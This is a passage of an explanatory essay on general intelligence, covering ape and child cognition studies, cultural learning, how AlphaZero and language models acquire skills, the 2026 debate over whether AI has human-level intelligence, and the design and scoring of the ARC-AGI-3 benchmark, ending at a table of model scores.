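Yudkowsky also accepts that no mind can solve everything. For example, a long random string can be run through a hash function, a scrambling procedure that is easy to perform and practically impossible to reverse. A superintelligent machine that doesn't have the original string could not produce it, even though a trivial program with the string in its memory could. He thinks it would be a fallacy to conclude from such cases that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is unremarkable.

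This comparative claim is much easier to defend than Hassabis's, and it is enough to distinguish humans from a chess computer. It doesn't explain why humans are ahead in tasks as different as shipbuilding, metalwork and algebra. Yudkowsky infers that such tasks share much of their underlying mental work, which human brains do better. Humans may instead be exceptional mainly at learning from one another, and acquire their other skills that way.

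### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested two explanations of human intelligence against each other in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. If humans have more general intelligence, young children should outperform apes on every kind of task. If humans are specially good at absorbing culture, children should outperform apes on social tasks first and only match them on the rest.

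The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees with an average age of ten, and 32 orangutans with an average age of six. The children could talk but were years away from school. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two quantities was larger. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests over several days.

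| Correct responses (%) | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The chimpanzees and children scored equally on the physical tasks overall, but differed widely on some of them. When a reward was out of reach and a stick was available, 74% of the chimpanzees used the stick to get it, compared with 23% of the children. The children were better at inferring from a noise where a reward was hidden, scoring 85% to the chimpanzees' 61%. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves open another explanation, that humans may have a general ability to understand causes they cannot see, including what other people perceive,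 want or know (theory of mind).

The social result also depends heavily on one task, social learning, in which the participant watched someone solve a simple but unobvious problem and then tried to solve it. The task had only three trials but makes up a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still substantial.

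Later results make the tie on physical tasks harder to interpret. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons and found results largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar results for ravens. If these tests barely distinguish monkeys or ravens from apes, they may also miss a real difference in general ability between children and chimpanzees.

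Social learning and general ability may be compatible explanations of intelligence. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared two species in zoos, where living conditions were similar. Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones. This fits the idea that a species with more opportunities to learn from others also evolves to learn better alone.

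### Accumulated culture

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans succeed mainly because of culture, since each generation inherits techniques that no individual could have worked out in a lifetime. He supports this with cases of lost explorers, who had large brains and strong motives but had not learned the local culture's techniques. In 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior. They ate a fern called nardoo, but did not prepare it as the local Yandruwandha people did to remove its toxic effects. Both men died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

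In some of Henrich's cases, people would do worse by reasoning for themselves than by copying their elders. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains compounds that release cyanide. People in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate, wash and boil it over several days, which keeps them healthy, though they don't know why. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a sensible cook might well drop the other steps. The resulting poisoning would build up over years, and the cook would probably never connect it with the shortcut.

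A toy model shows why copying matters so much. Suppose each generation of a group invents one useful technique and passes on 90% of what it knows. The stock of techniques grows until losses equal gains, at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 techniques. Doubling the rate of invention would raise this limit to 20, but passing on 99% instead of 90% would raise it from 10 to 100.

Culture cannot be the whole explanation, because somebody has to invent the techniques, and chimpanzees raised among humans do not learn engineering. Supporters of a rival view hold that humans evolved "improvisational intelligence", a flexible ability to solve local problems, which learning from others supplements. Henrich's cases do show that a lone human is much less capable than humanity as a whole. This matters when comparing humans with machines, because "humans can design aircraft" is true of a civilization but of almost no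 individual. Language models also inherit accumulated culture, through the text they train on.

### Imagining the future

The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis stress a different ability, which they call mental time travel. In *The evolution of foresight* (2007), they argue that humans can relive past events and imagine future ones in detail, and that both depend on much the same mental processes. Some people with amnesia, for example, can neither recall events from their own past nor describe what they might do tomorrow. People can combine parts of their memories into new scenes, which lets them prepare for something that has never happened. They can also prepare for future needs, as when someone who has just eaten shops for dinner. Suddendorf and Corballis found no convincing evidence that other animals have the full ability.

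Chimpanzees may have some foresight. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, they seem to build their night nests in the direction of the tree where they expect to feed the next morning. This is planning for a familiar need a few hours ahead. It doesn't show that chimpanzees can imagine an unfamiliar situation and prepare for it, the ability that makes foresight useful across so many kinds of task.

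### Darwin's view and "Darwin's mistake"

Charles Darwin held in 1871 that the minds of humans and other animals differ in degree and not in kind, though he called the difference "enormous" (quoted in Penn, 2011, *why are we so odd?*).

In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argued that Darwin was wrong to think human and animal minds differ only in degree and not in kind. Many animals can learn about relations they can perceive, such as that two objects look alike. Only humans, they claim, can reason systematically about relations between relations. A preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although birds look nothing like dogs. To do this, the child has to separate the role (an animal's home) from the objects that fill it (the nest and the doghouse).

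Other researchers had credited baboons and pigeons with similar reasoning because they passed matching tests. In one such test, an animal that sees AA has to choose BB over CD, and one that sees EF has to choose GH over JJ. Penn and colleagues point out that the animal could pass by judging how varied each display looks, without any concept of sameness. An experiment by Joël Fagot's team supports this explanation. Two baboons and two humans learned the task with displays of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. When the researchers reduced the sample displays to two icons, the humans did almost as well as before. The baboons still did well when the two icons were the same but fell to chance when they were different.

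Entropy, a measure of variety, explains the pattern. A display of identical icons has an entropy of 0 bits. Sixteen different icons have 4 bits, which is easy to tell from 0, but two different icons have only 1 bit, which is harder. An animal that estimates variety would make the same errors as the baboons.

The article appeared with replies from other researchers, many of them critical. Irene Pepperberg cited her parrot Alex, who could look at two new objects and say whether their color, shape or material was the same, or "none" if nothing was. He later said "none", without training, when asked which of two equally large objects was bigger. Penn and colleagues agreed that animals can grasp perceptual similarity categorically, but denied that this amounts to reasoning about abstract roles.

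Edward Wasserman observed that newborn humans also show no sign of higher-order reasoning. Children develop it only after years of enriching experience, and he suggested that animals might get further with a comparable upbringing. Michael Siegal and Rosemary Varley complained that Penn and colleagues explained away every nonverbal success and would be satisfied only by an animal that could talk. José Luis Bermúdez argued that the proposal merely redescribed the difference it was supposed to explain.

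Some critics looked for the source of the difference outside the brain. Louise Barrett suggested that people may be able to solve logic problems with imaginary diagrams only because they first drew real ones. Lupyan, in *Taking symbols for granted?*, likewise asked whether external symbol systems produce the difference. If they do, it comes largely from culture, as Henrich would expect.

Wasserman also noticed that Penn and colleagues describe a difference in kind as a difference in the degree to which minds approximate a symbol system. They explain that all biological differences are ultimately a matter of degree, and that "discontinuity" refers to a large gap between species alive today. Suddendorf attributed the gap to the extinction of humanity's closest relatives, and Penn and colleagues agreed that it would vanish if every creature that ever lived were still alive. Such a gap could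 arise through a long series of small improvements, so it is not enough for a difference of kind in the strict sense.

Their account of the brain comes closer to the strict sense. They favor a computer model of reasoning called LISA, in which a system for binding roles to the things that fill them is added to a simpler memory system. They infer that a larger brain alone is unlikely to have produced the human ability. Drew Rendall, John Vokey and Hugh Notman questioned the need for a new component. They cited a statistical method that uses only a large body of text. It records which words occur in which contexts, then compresses those records to recover relations of meaning that nobody programmed in. They suggested that human reasoning might come from the same associative learning that other animals use, with far more data and computing power.

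Penn and colleagues declared themselves "happy to be hostage to empirical fortune" and proposed a set of nonverbal experiments that could prove them wrong.

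## How AI systems went from single tasks to many

AlphaGo learned from expert games before playing against itself. Its successor AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules and learned to play chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) better than any human, but each trained network could play only one game. Language models later learned many skills from a single course of training. This difference in range comes mostly from what the two kinds of system take in, what they produce and what their training rewards.

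### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero has one neural network with two outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability, a first guess at how good the move is. The value output estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

AlphaZero then checks these guesses with a search. During training, it runs 800 simulations before every move. Each simulation has three steps:

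1. From the current position, follow the highest-scoring move, then the highest-scoring reply, and so on, until the line reaches a position that the search has not seen before.
2. Run the network on the new position.
3. Pass the network's value estimate back along the line and update the average value of every move in it.

Leaving out a constant that adjusts the balance, the score in step 1 is:

average value + P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

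P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the number that have tried any move from this position. The second term is a bonus for moves that look promising but that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move. In the invented position below, the search has run 36 simulations, so √N is 6.

| Move | P | n | Average value | Bonus | Score |
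|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.2 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

The network rated A higher, but the next simulation will examine B because lines starting with B have turned out better so far. If B keeps doing well, it will get most of the remaining simulations, and AlphaZero will probably play it.

The network learns from these searches. AlphaZero plays millions of games against itself, and training adjusts the value estimates toward the actual results. Training also adjusts each move's probability toward the share of simulations that the move received. If B received 600 of the 800 simulations, training raises its probability from 0.2 toward 0.75. The improved network then makes the next searches better, which gives it better targets to learn from. In chess, this training took nine hours and 44 million games on thousands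 of specialized chips.

### Why the skill stays in one game

AlphaZero's chess network takes in a set of 8 × 8 grids that record where each piece stands. Its policy output is a list of 4,672 numbers, one for each way a piece could move. The network has no way to take in a Go stone or a sentence, or to output a word.

The search also needs a program that applies the rules exactly, so that it can try a move, see the new position and take the move back. Nobody has such a program for a negotiation or a court case. The value output is just as specific, since it estimates only who will win a game of chess.

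Tiny changes to a task could make narrow systems of this period fail. In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), a Quanta Magazine interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, the host recalls her example of a program that excelled at an Atari game. When someone moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the program had to learn the game again.

### How predicting text produces many skills

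A language model avoids AlphaZero's problem with inputs and outputs because it uses text for both. A legal question, a computer program and a chess game in written notation are all sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One network can therefore take in any of them and answer in text.

*Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell's Yale Review essay on the strengths and failures of language models, illustrates pretraining with the unfinished sentence "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". The model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, which should be high for "deserved" and very low for "grapes". The higher the probability it gave the word that actually follows, the smaller the error. A probability of 1/16 for "deserved" means an error of 4 bits, and a probability of 1/2 means an error of 1 bit.

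Learning grammar reduces a model's prediction error in nearly every sentence, but predicting many words takes other skills. To continue "The train left at 9:40 and took 35 minutes, so it arrived at", a model has to add. It could memorize the answers to such problems, but there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and one procedure for addition covers them all, so a network with limited capacity does better to learn the procedure. This is the step from Alice's routes to Beth's map. It does not happen for every skill, so researchers have to test case by case whether a model has memorized answers or learned a procedure.

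Researchers disagree about how much a system can learn by predicting text. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, quoted by Mitchell, said in 2023 that a network trained this way is learning a world model that includes people's hopes and motivations. LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Many leading models now also train on images and sound, so they no longer quite fit that description.

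### Picking up a task from the prompt

A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. If a user types "4 → 9, 7 → 15, 10 →", the model may continue with 21, because the rule is to double the number and add one. The model's weights stay the same, but the examples change what the network computes because they are part of its input.

Anthropic's researchers traced a simple form of in-context learning to parts of the network called induction heads. Suppose a story introduces a character named Zelmira Quonk. When "Zelmira" comes up again, an induction head finds the earlier "Zelmira" and raises the probability of the word that followed it, "Quonk". This is only copying, but it works even for names that appear nowhere in the training data.

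Language models learned to pick up new tasks from examples in their input through training to predict text, so nobody had to design this ability. Documents repeat names, follow formats and give several worked examples before an exercise, so a model predicts the rest of a document better if it uses the start. AlphaZero could not take up a new game this way, and someone had to train another network for it.

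### How reinforcement learning adds reasoning

Pretraining leaves models weak at long problems because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step calculation correctly only 36% of the time. If it fixes half of its errors, the figure rises to 60%. Published solutions rarely include the author's mistakes, so a model trained to predict these solutions gets little practice at noticing and correcting mistakes.

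Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks provides that practice. For example, a model might make eight attempts at a math problem with a known answer, and a program might score each correct attempt 1 and each wrong attempt 0. If two are correct, the average score is 0.25. One common method subtracts this average from each score, which gives correct attempts +0.75 and wrong attempts −0.25. Training then makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely.

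Attempts in which the model checks its work or splits the problem into parts tend to succeed more often, so these habits become more common over many problems, even though nobody grades the individual steps.

AlphaZero also learned by reinforcement, from the results of its games, but unlike a language model it could start from random weights. A random chess player sometimes beats another random player, which gives both something to learn from. A random network that produced text would almost never write a correct proof, so it would get almost no rewards to learn from. Pretraining makes correct answers likely enough to turn up occasionally, and reinforcement learning then makes them more frequent.

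The habits can help with problems outside the training set, but the method needs a reliable check on the result. Judgment tasks have no such check, which is one reason models have improved less on them.

### What one kind of model could do by 2026

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four pairs. Slanting the square until one diagonal is also one unit long adds a fifth. Erdős conjectured that with very many points, the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Steven Strogatz, the mathematician who interviewed Mitchell, said the solution joined two parts of mathematics in a way nobody had really tried before, and that mathematicians would highly admire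 a person who did this.

Language models have also produced striking results in other fields:

- **Conversation:** In a Turing test, judges exchange text messages with people and machines and try to tell them apart. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego reports that judges in a 2025 experiment took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans.
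- **Software:** Agents can draft new features and fix bugs after a single request from a user.
- **Law:** Models do very well on the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass before they can practice.

In the comments on a philosophy blog post, Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the legal scholar Brian Leiter observed that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because models learn from written opinions, while judges often decide for reasons they leave out of those opinions. If so, a model could read every published case and still miss some of the reasons behind judges' decisions.

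### The claim that this is general intelligence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it does. They used a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. This requires breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within them). It doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no individual human has either.

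Chen and colleagues rank the evidence for general intelligence by how demanding it is. The Turing-test level covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make. They credit the leading models with the first two levels and argue that this is more evidence than people normally ask of one another.

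Chen and colleagues argue by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the explanation that best accounts for the evidence. A person who finds a broken window and an empty jewelry box infers a burglar. People likewise infer intelligence from conversation and problem solving, because nobody can look inside another person's head. Chen and colleagues want to apply the same standard to machines.

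Several of Chen and colleagues' replies to objections depend on what "general intelligence" includes. To critics who say that models lack goals of their own, they answer that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent if it gave accurate answers, even if it spoke only when asked. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Will Conner objects that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations, and that the oracle example doesn't show otherwise. The example does support the narrower claim that a system can answer well without goals. It doesn't settle the question of strategic thinking, since an oracle could describe an excellent plan for a company without pursuing any plan itself.

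Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models have no bodies with the example of Stephen Hawking, who they say communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech and was no less intelligent for it. Conner points out that Hawking was still an embodied human. Daniel Story argues that if general intelligence is defined as doing what humans can do, and some of that involves controlling a body, then requiring bodily control is not bias against machines. Chen and colleagues could avoid this objection by limiting their claim to non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues did with their levels.

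Chen and colleagues are less convincing when they answer the objection that models need far more data than children do. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who took a year. That is true as long as the rules stay the same, but if they changed tomorrow, most people would bet on the master who needed only a year. The reply therefore works for definitions based on performing tasks but not for Chollet's, which is based on learning them.

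### Whether the mechanism undermines the inference

The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on Daily Nous that the right behavior does not prove intelligence, because a large enough table of questions and stored answers would behave the same way without being intelligent. He added that an inference to the best explanation must use all the evidence, including how engineers built the system. Similarly, a shopper can normally recognize fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that someone has been making convincing fakes.

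Maudlin's table succeeds as an argument against defining intelligence purely by behavior, but it is much weaker as an explanation of real models. A table with an answer for every possible message of 1,000 characters, using 30 symbols, would need about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ entries, and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A model that fits in a data center and gives good answers to new questions must use regularities that cover many cases. Maudlin replies that language models prove an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the table, but this assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

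In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objected that people have no explanation for human behavior other than intelligence, whereas they already know how a language model works. Engineers built it to predict tokens by statistical optimization, which he considers enough to explain what it does. In his view, showing that a model is intelligent would require evidence that this mechanism cannot fully explain its behavior.

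This standard is too strict, because any physical system has some mechanism. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, humans would fail Vannacci's test too. Knowing what a system was trained to do also reveals little about the procedures it learned. A model trained to predict tokens could memorize 810,000 sums or learn to add. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) likewise argue in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that people who dismiss models as "just next-token predictors" need to justify the claim further. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, told Johnson that researchers built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

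The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) denies that the question is one of best explanation. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, he compares AI with stage magic. A magician's methods can only simulate magic, however impressive the tricks become. Feser thinks a computer's methods can likewise only simulate thought, because they respond to the form of symbols and never to their meaning. His argument concerns what thinking is, so it places no clear limit on what a machine can do. Mathematicians can use a model's valid proof whether or not they call the process thinking.

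Salvaggio (2026) makes a more practical objection in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. Developers optimize models to produce humanlike language, so it is circular to treat that language as evidence of a humanlike mind. This objection greatly weakens the Turing-test result but has little force against the unit distance result, because mathematicians can check a proof however humanlike it sounds.

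### Whether the tests show real ability

Critics also say that models only interpolate, filling in gaps between their training examples. The distinction between interpolating and extrapolating is clear when a model uses a single measurement, such as floor area. A model trained on houses of 80 to 200 square meters interpolates when it estimates the price of a 120-square-meter house and extrapolates when it estimates the price of a 500-square-meter one.

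The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is much less useful when the data has many features. Suppose a system has seen 99 random examples. On any one feature, a new example has a 98% chance of falling between the smallest and largest values seen. With 100 independent features, the chance that it falls within the range on all of them is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 1,000 features, it is about two in a billion. As a commenter on Leiter Reports explained, nearly everything a network does with new inputs therefore counts as extrapolation in the usual sense. The commenter also thinks induction heads fit the interpolation account poorly.

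In February 2026, another commenter on the same post wrote that there was no reason to expect original proofs from language models, because such proofs require extrapolation. The unit distance conjecture was resolved three months later.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a more careful case in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a reply in *Nature*. They say that AI solutions to Erdős problems mostly recombine existing techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure. Obscurity does not explain the unit distance result, since that problem was famous and had been open for 80 years. The point about recombination may still hold, but much human mathematics also combines known ideas. Mitchell, who is skeptical of many claims about AI, said she considers it creative to combine two unexpected things and get something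 that works.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues are more persuasive about errors than Chen and colleagues, who say that models' false statements do not rule out intelligence because people also have false memories and biases. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which humans and models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their final ratings often agreed. But when evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to give confident answers even when the material included warnings about uncertainty. The comparison with human error therefore misses an important difference in how well people and models can detect that they might be wrong.

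Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and reports that few firms earn meaningful returns from it. Companies can be slow to use a capable technology, so these figures are a poor measure of what the models can do.

Mitchell is mainly concerned with the difference between performance and competence. A student who memorized a solution from the textbook performs well on that problem but fails on a slightly different one. In one case she describes, an AI system could answer questions about diagrams in scientific papers even after researchers removed the diagrams, because the wording of the questions gave away the answers. Similarly, GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones.

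She also cites a study by Apple researchers that added irrelevant details to simple math problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. The models did substantially worse when problems contained such details, which shows that a model can score highly despite a poor grasp of a problem. The study tested models from 2025 or earlier, so it doesn't show that current models have the same fault.

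Chen and colleagues say a system has a world model if it can predict what would happen under different circumstances. Mitchell's recent work gives a mixed picture of such abilities. A model can write a coherent short story and then make strange mistakes when asked about it. She suggests that understanding has many dimensions and that a model may have some without others.

Researchers could easily test how general AlphaZero or the Atari program was by giving it a different task. Mitchell says she no longer knows how to talk about transfer when a model has been "trained on everything". A model that succeeds at an apparently new task may have been trained on something similar, and developers usually don't publish enough about the data for outsiders to check. Tests with deliberately unfamiliar tasks, such as ARC-AGI-3, have therefore become important.

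Chen and colleagues are right that the leading models are general in the sense that they can perform many kinds of task, but the evidence that a humanlike ability underlies that performance is much weaker. *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025) fittingly answers "You could call it that if you'd like", and adds that nobody was having this argument ten years earlier.

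### Uneven ability and strange intelligence

People who can solve advanced math problems can nearly always solve elementary ones. AI systems often break this pattern, which researchers call "jagged intelligence". In one example from the comments on Leiter Reports, models asked for a picture of a possum with its body parts labeled drew the possum well, but might put the label "ear" on a foot. One commenter blamed a lack of experience with the world outside text. Another, who works on computer vision, thought that developers had trained the language and vision parts separately and joined them later, and expected models to pass the test within one to three years. If the second explanation is right, the failure is an engineering problem rather than a difference in kind.

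Some of the unevenness in models' abilities comes from how they learn. Pretraining gives them more practice with things people often write about, and people rarely write about where a possum's ears are. Reinforcement learning then makes them better at tasks where a program can check the answer. Sutskever thinks the problem is more fundamental, and said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

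In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that people should expect this pattern. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for AI that exceeds humans at some tasks and falls well below them at others. She warns that people who wait for AI to resemble a normal human may be caught off guard when it surpasses them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it resembles typical human intelligence in what it does or how it works. AI is strange in both respects. It can combine superhuman and subhuman ability even within one domain, as when a model produces a brilliant insight and then an error few humans would make.

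Some researchers reject the usual picture that AI advances along a single line from narrow to human-level to superhuman. Like Legg and Hutter, they think of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, but they see no neutral way to weight the goals and environments. Without weights, one system ranks above another only if it is ahead in every ability where they differ. If two systems differ in ten unrelated abilities and each is equally likely to be ahead in any one of them, the chance that the same system is ahead in all ten is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512.

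Language models' scores on different benchmarks share a strong common factor, so the models can be ranked against one another fairly well. But humans need not fit the same pattern, because their strengths and weaknesses come from different causes. A model can improve steadily on the common factor, beat most people at mathematics early on, and still be worse than a child at labeling a possum.

On this view, a single result proves less. Researchers can alter a photograph in ways that people don't notice but that make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Critics often take such errors as proof that the classifier understands nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments in which classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the image that humans cannot see. They compare the errors to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people lack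 general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high IQ test score does not show that a model has the broad abilities that usually go with that score in a person.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is strongest against close comparisons, such as whether a particular model has reached "human level". They accept that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure, so the distinction between narrow and general is still useful at the extremes. It would also be useful if a future system outperformed people at practically every task, because that system would rank above them however anyone weighted the tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this is unlikely as long as AI and human brains work so differently, but two different designs can do the same tasks without each keeping some advantage, as with horses and cars on a highway.

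## Learning an unfamiliar task without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games without instructions. It is the most direct comparison so far of how people and AI models handle something new, because both play each game for the first time and start with the same information. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released it in March 2026, when the best models scored below 1%. By September, one model was finishing nearly every game, usually in fewer moves than a typical successful human player.

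### The earlier puzzles

Chollet's original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, each show a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's contest. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combines several rules in each puzzle. People take about five minutes to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. The best contest entry of 2025 solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

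Some of this progress may come from practice. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the solutions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, suggests that something like this happened, intentionally or not. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or explain which number stood for which color. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", matching the color code of the ARC puzzles.

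### What the player sees and has to work out

On each turn of an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player receives a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo the last action or select a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is an easy introduction. The models' prompt includes the fact that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win, but it doesn't explain what counts as winning.

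Like Chollet's earlier puzzles, the games require no special knowledge, so the designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also tested whether levels could be won by luck, and outside the introductory levels they wanted a player acting at random to win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

The foundation says the games test four abilities. In a hypothetical game, the grid shows a blue square, a gray bar and a yellow ring.

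- Exploration means getting information by acting. The player tries the keys and finds that they move the square, then clicks on the bar and sees it turn.
- Modeling means finding rules that predict what will happen next. The player concludes that each click gives the bar a quarter turn and that the square can't pass through it.
- Goal-setting means identifying a state worth reaching without instructions. The ring has had no function so far, so the player guesses that the square belongs inside it.
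- Planning and execution means finding actions that lead there and changing them when something unexpected happens. The player turns the bar once and moves right, but has to find another route when a second bar swings into the way.

The paper calls goal-setting a "cornerstone of autonomy" and links it to the player's own drive. The games require less, because the designer has already decided what counts as winning, the prompt includes an instruction to win, and the level ends when the player wins. The player therefore has to work out the designer's goal from the game's feedback. None of the games tests whether a system can decide for itself what is worth pursuing.

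### How people did

The foundation invited members of the public to 90-minute sessions in San Francisco and paid them $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. The 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and half the attempts lasted less than seven and a half minutes. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

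The ARC Prize Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but this does not mean that a typical person can solve all of them. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and players finished the game in 145 of them, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

### The scoring rule

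A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the middle one as the human baseline. If there are two in the middle, it takes the slower one. The level score is:

(human baseline ÷ model's actions)²

Because the ratio is squared, a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game is the average of its level scores weighted by level number, because later levels require the player to have learned more. The total score is the average across all games.

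In this invented example, the game has only five levels:

| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | not finished | 0.00 | 5 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | | 15 | 4.03 |

The model finished four of the five levels but scored only 4.03 ÷ 15, or about 27%. Even if it had used fewer actions on those four, it could have scored at most 10 ÷ 15, or 67%.

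A model that beats the baseline can earn slightly over 100% for a level. The paper's text puts the maximum at 115%, but its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%. ARC Prize's current *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* limits the level score to 115%, so the cap applies after squaring.

The cap matters because extra credit on some levels can make up for weak play on others, so a model can score 100% without matching the baseline on every level. In a five-level game, a model with the maximum score on the first four levels could use about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last one and still score 100%. Under the printed formula, it could use 68% more.

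The human baseline is also higher than it sounds. momom2, a forum user, complained that the foundation designed its measure to guarantee high human scores, because the baseline comes only from people who succeeded. The complaint is partly right. Suppose ten people try a level, and five complete it in 20, 24, 30, 45 and 80 actions. The baseline is 30, so the third-fastest player scores 100%. But the average score for all ten is only 39%, because the five who failed score zero.

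OpenAI estimated from the public records of play that the average human tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but this one fits well with the 42% of attempts that succeeded. A score of 100% therefore represents a capable player, and a model scoring 50% would do about as well as an average member of the public. The models of March 2026 scored far below 50% too.

### Scores from March to November 2026

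ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and when the history gets too long, it replaces older parts with a summary. Neither provides tools such as a program for running code.

| Month | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
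|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
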